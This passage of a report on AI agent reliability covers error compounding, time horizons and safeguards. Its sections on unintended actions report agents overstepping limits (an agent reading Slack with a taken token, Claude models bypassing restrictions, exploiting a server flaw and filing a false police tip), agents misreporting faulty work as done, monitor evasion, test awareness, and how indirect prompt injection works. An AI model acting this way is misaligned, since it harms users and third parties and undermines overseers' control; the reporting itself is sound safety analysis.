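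*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the number of steps after which success falls to a given rate s. That number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. Success falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that an agent can handle tasks ten times as long, so short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

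### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward measure of task length because one harness may send five clicks separately where another sends them in a single batch. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate. The agent itself may take much less time than the expert.

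Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human minutes. Success then halves with each further unit of task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

```
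success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)
```

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the model predicts these horizons at stricter standards:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The model also implies that an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily finish a two-day project, because it has to succeed on both days. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

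Errors compound only if the parts of a task depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Similarly, an agent that files a thousand separate expense claims may get some wrong without spoiling the rest.

Ord's half-life model fitted METR's early data about as well as the curve METR used, and it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the fits by eye, without a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, not far from the 19 minutes the model predicts. The fit was worse for GPT-5. According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

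In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, in which a number k determines whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. When k = 1, the rate is constant, as in the half-life model. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggests that the failure rate falls for both and that people do better on very long tasks.

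But an agent's failure rate can appear to fall just because the data combine different kinds of tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't rule out a constant failure rate within each task, or even a rising one.

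*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating. On this view, agents fail at long tasks because those tasks tend to be harder, and splitting a long task into short steps might not help much.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while the flexible curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Ord now calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and an employer who needs 99% reliability can't work out that horizon from a headline figure.

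### Repairs, repeated errors and mistakes that spread

Agents can repair some errors, so they complete long tasks more often than p to the power n implies. If an agent errs at 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, 0.1% of its steps end in a lasting mistake, and its success rate over 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. An agent can correct a wrong date while the form is still open, but repair is less useful after it has submitted the claim.

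Some errors also recur on every attempt. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, while about 60% would be expected if runs were independent. In the study of browser-based office work, items that some models missed on every attempt accounted for much of the score those models lost.

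Errors also cluster within tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 meets every criterion in nearly a fifth of Harvey AI's legal tasks. A typical task has 56 criteria, and if the model's misses were spread at random, it would meet all of them less than 1% of the time. Multiplying an average success rate over many requirements can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model meets them all.

Other effects make long tasks harder than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a failure of execution.

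All but the two smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half, so the model's accuracy on individual turns was falling as the runs went on.

To test whether longer context explains the drop in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which shows that length has an effect. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But when the history contained more errors, even these models made more errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning. A likely reason is that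 training teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, and another wrong total fits a record full of wrong totals.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at a task instead of continuing a pattern. They also suggest that the model approached each turn afresh because the harness had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

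Leading agents in late 2026 reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense is probably a smaller problem for them. But a wrong fact in the record can still mislead them. If an agent writes down the wrong exchange rate at step 30, careful reasoning at step 200 will still produce a wrong total unless the agent checks the rate. Compaction could remove old mistakes from the context, but it could also keep one in the summary and state it as fact.

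Zhao found that the same steps can become harder just because they are part of a longer task. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to carry out a chain of multiplications and additions with either 24 or 48 steps, the first 24 of which were identical. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, which implies error rates of about 0.6% and 1.4% per step. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

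Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, the lists added only 144 tokens. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a leading agent operating a desktop. But the result weakens predictions of performance on long tasks from performance on short ones, because p can fall as n grows. It also complicates Zhao's own analysis of METR's repeated runs, because that analysis assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. The analysis found no evidence that failure rates decline within a task and some evidence that they rise for several leading models.

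### Success once and success every time

Two measures distinguish what an agent can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Imagine two assistants that each complete 90% of expense claims. Assistant A has a 90% chance on every claim, while assistant B always completes nine kinds of claim out of ten and never completes the tenth. Over four attempts:

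| | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1 − 0.1^4 = 99.99% | 0.9^4 = 65.6% |
| Assistant B | 90% | 90% |

Assistant A is better if someone can easily recognize a good result and try again when necessary. Assistant B is easier to manage for unattended work because the employer can learn which claims not to give it.

Testers usually estimate both pass^k and pass@k by running a task a few more than k times. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six, and five of those leave out the failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, while the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

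In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around pass^k using questions that most people find easy. The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The other versions in a family might rename the objects or change the layout but require the same skill. The strictest score requires a model to answer all four versions correctly on four attempts each, so all 16 answers must be correct.

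| Model | One attempt | Four of four attempts | Four of four on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Astra's middle score is almost the same as its single-attempt score, so it gives nearly the same quality of answer every time. Most of its losses come from particular versions that it repeatedly gets wrong. If its errors were random, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time.

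Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model never got right and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on just one of the four versions. Retrying may therefore do little to help a model like Astra, while a slightly different picture can make it fail. A company that tests an agent on one claim form should be wary of assuming it can handle a similar one.

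Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several older models had failed, so the error rates are higher than for easy questions in general. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts in the final set, but nobody tested them on 16 answers in a row. The exam involves no tools or long tasks. Its most relevant finding for computer use may be that 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, since misreading the screen was also a leading cause of lost points in office work.

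In a Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

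Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was merely rephrased. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

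The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that fails all five runs counts as perfectly consistent. If it improves to four successes out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved agent. Some of the apparent stagnation could therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The overall score also penalizes agents for varying their steps or their costs between runs, which may not matter if the result is right. The finding that agents often fail tasks they can solve doesn't depend on how these scores are defined.

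METR's data allow a rough check on longer tasks. Zhao cites an analysis that compares the ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of their runs. The second length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. It would be four times shorter if the half-life model held and all tasks of the same length were equally hard. The two lengths would be equal if an agent always passed or always failed any given task. Real agents are somewhere in between, which fits METR's description of GPT-5.

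### Time horizons in software and in computer use

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success. If the horizon shrank in the same proportion as GPT-5's did between 50% and 80% success, a 40-hour horizon would fall to about seven hours. Under the half-life model, it would fall to about 13 hours.

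Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

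Horizons on a company's own work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

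Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days if measured on chess. In 2025, METR found that horizons in many domains showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths. The best agents at the time completed just over 40% of the computer-use tasks in OSWorld, which implies a 50% horizon of less than about two minutes, compared with an hour or more for software.

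Computer-use horizons have grown a great deal since then, but they are still far shorter than software horizons. Fable 5.1 completes about 42% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take humans a median of 1.6 hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps an hour, compared with a work week for software, though the comparison is crude. On less familiar systems, such as the iPhone in OS-Omni, the horizon is still only minutes.

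In 2025, the horizon was short mostly because agents were bad at using the screen. That still explains the iPhone results well, but not the results for office work on a desktop, since Astra often fails in AutomationBench, where it doesn't have to use a screen. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to be between self-contained problems and work with scattered information and many rules, whether or not the agent has to use a screen.

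## Unintended actions and planted instructions

Even if an agent could file the expense claim correctly every time, the employee would still have to decide whether to give it a mailbox, a bank login and the right to submit claims. In a test, an agent works on a disposable computer that the testers can reset, but some actions in real accounts can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that a client has read, and a bank may not be able to recover money sent to the wrong person. Strangers also write much of what the agent reads, because anyone who knows the employee's address can put text in the mailbox.

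An agent can do harm in two ways that completion rates don't measure. It may take an action nobody asked for while trying to finish the job, like the agent in OSWorld 2.0 that filled a disk with audio files. Or it may follow instructions that somebody else has planted. Greater skill doesn't automatically reduce either risk, and it gives the agent more ways around an obstacle.

### Bad outcomes in OpenAI's tests

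OpenAI published results from an internal safety benchmark for computer use when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score is the share of tasks that end badly.

| Model | Without added review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

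OpenAI picked tasks likely to provoke misbehavior, so Sol's 22% rate of harm on the test doesn't apply to ordinary work. All the models ran in a generic harness, without the protections that users of OpenAI's products normally get. OpenAI both designed the test and trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra's lead over the Claude models might be smaller on a test designed by someone else.

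In Codex's auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands before they run. If the reviewer judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Auto-review cut Sol's rate by four-fifths but Astra's by only a quarter. Sol still had a higher rate with a reviewer than Astra had without one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of a similar test in email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. The tasks have vague instructions, similar-looking files or complicated permissions, but each can be finished safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

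| Bad outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped most with transactions, probably because a purchase is easy to recognize. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent that doesn't recognize an attachment as confidential has no reason to ask before sending it. Neither set of results shows how many tasks the agents completed, and an agent that took no actions would score 0%, the best possible score.

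To get a rate closer to that of ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tool responses. A monitoring model flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

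One in 1,600 is a low rate for a single user, but a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would get about six of these actions daily. The true rate could be higher, because Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs.

### What Claude did on real websites

Similar things have happened outside simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real systems:

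- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get past limits in its own tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

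The best-known case involves a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, and it filled in the form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

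Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. This explanation fits the cases involving paywalled data and URL shorteners. The police tip seems different because nothing appears to have blocked the model. It apparently treated a live form as an exercise, and its skill at filling in forms made that easier.

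Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a rate to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic is still searching its records.

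Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. It says the tools blocked every case in the report. The suspension is a sensible precaution, but it means the evaluations can't currently include the live websites that customers' agents use every day.

The unintended actions that Anthropic describes in detail arose in everyday work such as web searches, form filling and data collection, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions that specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network could have prevented some of the failures.

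OpenAI reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute that supports this. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Users are rarely that careful. Anthropic acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. For example, an employee who types "get my Stanford trip reimbursed" hasn't listed what the agent must not do.

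### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text placed in a page or file to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, where the instructions arrive through an email, a web page, a file or a tool's response. Indirect attacks matter more here because the user does nothing wrong and may never see the text.

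The weakness arises because the employee's request and the contents of a stranger's email reach the model as tokens in the same context window. Developers can mark which is which and train the model to obey only the request, but this training instills a strong tendency that nothing in the attention mechanism enforces. If an email with an invoice also contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement, an agent that complies uses the employee's own permissions, so the mail system detects nothing unusual.

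Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. OpenAI tests them with GPT-Red, a model trained to find successful attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded. Against Astra, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so attackers it wasn't trained against may succeed more often.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks to test agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attacks aimed to cause harms such as stealing data or moving money. Within 15 attempts per scenario, they had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The Astra figure includes the effect of some of OpenAI's safeguards.

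An attacker needs to succeed only once, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a thousand times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but the attempts aren't independent, because some situations resist every attack. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. Attacks on a coding agent limited to terminal tools never succeeded, with or without safeguards.

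Newer models are probably more robust than Opus 4.6, just as Astra is more robust than Sol. All these rates come from attacks that specialists designed or selected, and TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use. An attacker also has to get the text to an agent that has something worth stealing. But given these rates, a company can't assume its agent will ignore every hostile email.

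### What safeguards cost

Asking a person before any consequential action takes the least computation but the most human attention. For the expense claim, the agent would interrupt once, just before submitting the form. OpenAI reduces the waiting in Codex by letting Astra ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. But someone who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. A request also contains only the agent's own account of the action, so it won't reveal that the agent misread €83 as €88.

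Whether the harness enforces the pause also matters, because a written confirmation policy works only if the model follows it. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. A harness that blocks a click until a person approves it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the developer has to specify in advance which clicks need approval, which is easy for a "Pay" button and hard for a button in an unfamiliar in-house program.

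The employer can also restrict what the agent can reach. It could give the agent read-only access to the bank, a mail folder containing only receipts, and no way to send messages outside the company. These restrictions still work when an attack fools the model completely, because the agent can't transfer money from an account it can only read. But they also directly reduce the range of tasks the agent can do. An agent that sees only the receipts folder will miss the finance department's message about the meal cap, and one that can't write to outsiders can't ask the hotel for a corrected invoice.

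AI developers, website owners and company administrators also limit what agents can do. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) spent two days in September checking whether Claude Code could read ordinary web pages. Anthropic's blocklist kept it away from Reddit, the BBC and The Economist, CNN's server rejected it, and Booking.com returned a blank page because of a check for automated visitors. These were small, informal tests of a tool that fetches pages, and an agent working through a real browser might get past some of the barriers. But a website's owner may not want agents there at all, however well they can browse. Within companies, administrators also have to decide whether to allow access, which OpenAI switched off by default for enterprise customers when it launched Astra.

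Automatic review takes less of people's time, but it uses extra computation, which OpenAI calls significant for its monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. It also sometimes stops legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. Through the API, the task stops, so a job left to run overnight may be unfinished in the morning. Review may also become less effective, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at evading them when OpenAI told it to try.

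### How much work this rules out

How much human time these safeguards take depends mostly on how often a job requires an action that is hard to undo. If the expense claim takes 60 steps and only the last is hard to undo, a person can approve it in a minute or two and the agent still does most of the work. The employee would have to look it over anyway, since agents often report faulty work as done. But if an agent at a refunds desk handles 60 refunds an hour and each approval takes a minute, somebody has to spend the whole hour approving them.

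An employer can get some of that time back by limiting how large a mistake the agent can make. It might let the agent pay refunds of up to €20 on its own and require a person to approve larger ones. This works for money, where small losses are tolerable and easy to count, but there is no obvious equivalent for a leaked medical record or a false tip to the police.

Jobs are hardest to hand over when the agent must read text from strangers, have access to private information and be able to send things out. Removing any one of these greatly reduces the damage a planted instruction can cause, but managing someone's inbox requires all three, as does much of sales, recruitment and customer support. Attacks still succeed in 8.5% of Gray Swan's scenarios within 15 attempts, so it would be reckless to leave even Astra unsupervised in such a role with broad permissions.

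An employer can reasonably let the best agents of late 2026 research, draft, calculate and edit backed-up files with little supervision in many kinds of work. Agents should mostly need a person's approval, or stay within a fixed limit, when they pay, publish, delete or write to outsiders. With these restrictions, agents are still useful in most office occupations but can take full charge of few. The restrictions could loosen quickly, since OpenAI's rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% to 2.4% between one flagship model and the next. Longer context windows or more accurate clicking would do little to loosen them.

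## Must these limits be removed before agents become broadly competent?

People who think these limits must be removed first usually point to office work. They argue that most of it is done in software built for people, and that most jobs depend on knowledge an employee gathers over months. If they are right, an agent that uses this software badly and starts each day knowing nothing about the employer will fail at most jobs, however well it reasons.

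### What a new employee picks up

Yu Su made this argument in the 2025 essay *Computer Use*. Every program has its own names and rules. An issue in GitHub, for example, is a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello. An agent can look those up, but Su thinks personal and unwritten knowledge is harder to acquire. People ordering groceries know which brands they care about and when a generic one will do, but they often can't state these preferences until they see the options. Employees learn from experience how to get a reimbursement through the company's portal. Su's most extreme example is Amazon's cloud console, whose hundreds of services combine into thousands of workflows. Professionals typically need months of training to be certified in it. Su doubts that any single fixed model can contain all this knowledge, and thinks a general agent is unlikely to acquire it without long practice on the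 job.

A colleague who has filed dozens of expense claims might know that the finance department rejects hotel invoices addressed to the employee instead of the company. If nobody wrote that down, a larger context window won't help, because there is no text to put in it. Su's argument therefore supports the claim that agents need to learn more strongly than the claim that they need longer windows.

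Su counts APIs, code and files as computer use, along with clicking and typing. By that definition, any agent that does office work on a computer is using a computer, so the claim that broad competence requires computer use is trivially true. The disputed claim is that agents need dependable control of the graphical interface.

### A score in which memory is worth a tenth

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability has its own set of tests and is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

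| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage is the only ability on which both models score zero. It covers learning from new experience and keeping what was learned, while retrieval covers recalling facts from training without making them up.

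In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the gaps by how much research each would take to close. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of them, including weak vision and invented facts. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, but smaller than the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Khoja, a co-author of the study, gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

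The context window and screen use both count for little in this scheme. Models' working memory for text is already at least human-level, and they lose working-memory points on images and sound. Fast pointer control is worth one point in a hundred. Khoja and Hiscott accept that a long context window can look like long-term memory, but they call this a "capability contortion" that isn't practical over weeks or months.

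This definition of AGI makes long-term memory necessary through its scoring. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%, so scoring above 95% takes more than half of the storage points. This requirement follows from the decision to model AGI on the human mind. It doesn't show that an agent without human-like memory would do poor work, and an employer who gets a correct claim has little reason to care if the agent remembered the rules or reread them. Khoja and Hiscott also suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability. If so, the ten scores shouldn't be added up, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 should both get zero overall because each scores zero on at least one ability.

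### Code in place of the screen

The usual argument that agents can do without the screen leaves out programs whose owners won't add an interface for agents, such as an old claims portal that the employer has no budget to replace. The argument has some support from Artificial Analysis' tests on Office files, where agents with code tools scored slightly higher than agents in a browser and cost much less to run. It will probably get stronger, since software companies that want agents as customers have a reason to add interfaces for them.

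It also leaves out work that someone has to look at. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes a freelance project that called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the accompanying 3D model was a malformed, untextured shape, which a client would have noticed on opening the file.

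The Center also built an AI judge to replace its human graders, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The Center attributes the gap to the judge's weak computer use, since grading a project properly means opening it in professional software and inspecting it. That may be part of the explanation, but the Center had set the judge's threshold using older models, whose faults may have been more obvious. An agent can also produce a picture of a 3D model with a typed command, so poor control of the mouse need not prevent it from checking the model.

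### Notes and search in place of memory

Searching stored records can replace remembering only if the records contain what matters and the agent recognizes it. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, is a good check on whether agents can do this. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects lasting several weeks, with the material scattered over thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

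Meeting every criterion is a hard standard, and newer models would probably do better. Still, the files contained much of what an employee would have learned over those weeks, so a lack of stored information probably explains only some of the failures. Someone who had worked on the project would also know how to judge what was in the files, such as which of four budgets people used and which complaint in the team chat was a joke. A search for "budget" returns all four budgets without identifying the one people used.

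Other knowledge is never recorded in a file, so neither a larger context window nor better computer use would give an agent access to it. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could do hour-long software tasks and most emails take far less than an hour, and an Epoch researcher answered with examples from their own inbox. To reply to a message about a possible job, an agent would have to know whether the researcher wanted the job. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. Giving an agent the calendar is easy, but giving it the conversations might mean recording people's working lives, which would raise privacy problems.

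### What mathematics shows

AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 with context windows of about a million tokens and hardly any use of a screen. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic used roughly 1,000 agents for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No single agent had to hold the whole proof in its context window. Each could presumably work on one part, which a proof checker could confirm immediately.

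So agents with a limited window can still reach high peak ability, at least where people can divide the work and check the pieces. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that hard intellectual work would require much longer memory was wrong. But this is much weaker evidence about breadth, because office work rarely comes with a ready way to check it, and its parts depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down. For example, however many agents planned an office move, they would all need to know which floor the legal department won't share with sales.

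### Continual learning and other missing abilities

Some writers agree that agents fall short but think the main obstacle is something else. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) that it is the lack of continual learning. He says people are useful at work mostly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. He compares a model to a saxophone student whose teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for the next student to read them and play well on the first attempt.

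Patel grants that models learn within a session. A model helping with an essay gives poor suggestions at first and good ones by the end, but it loses that understanding when the session closes. Compacting the session into a summary saves some of it, but Patel found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about this kind of learning. Khoja and Hiscott quote him as saying that developers might train models specifically to learn over the context, or even update a model's weights while it works.

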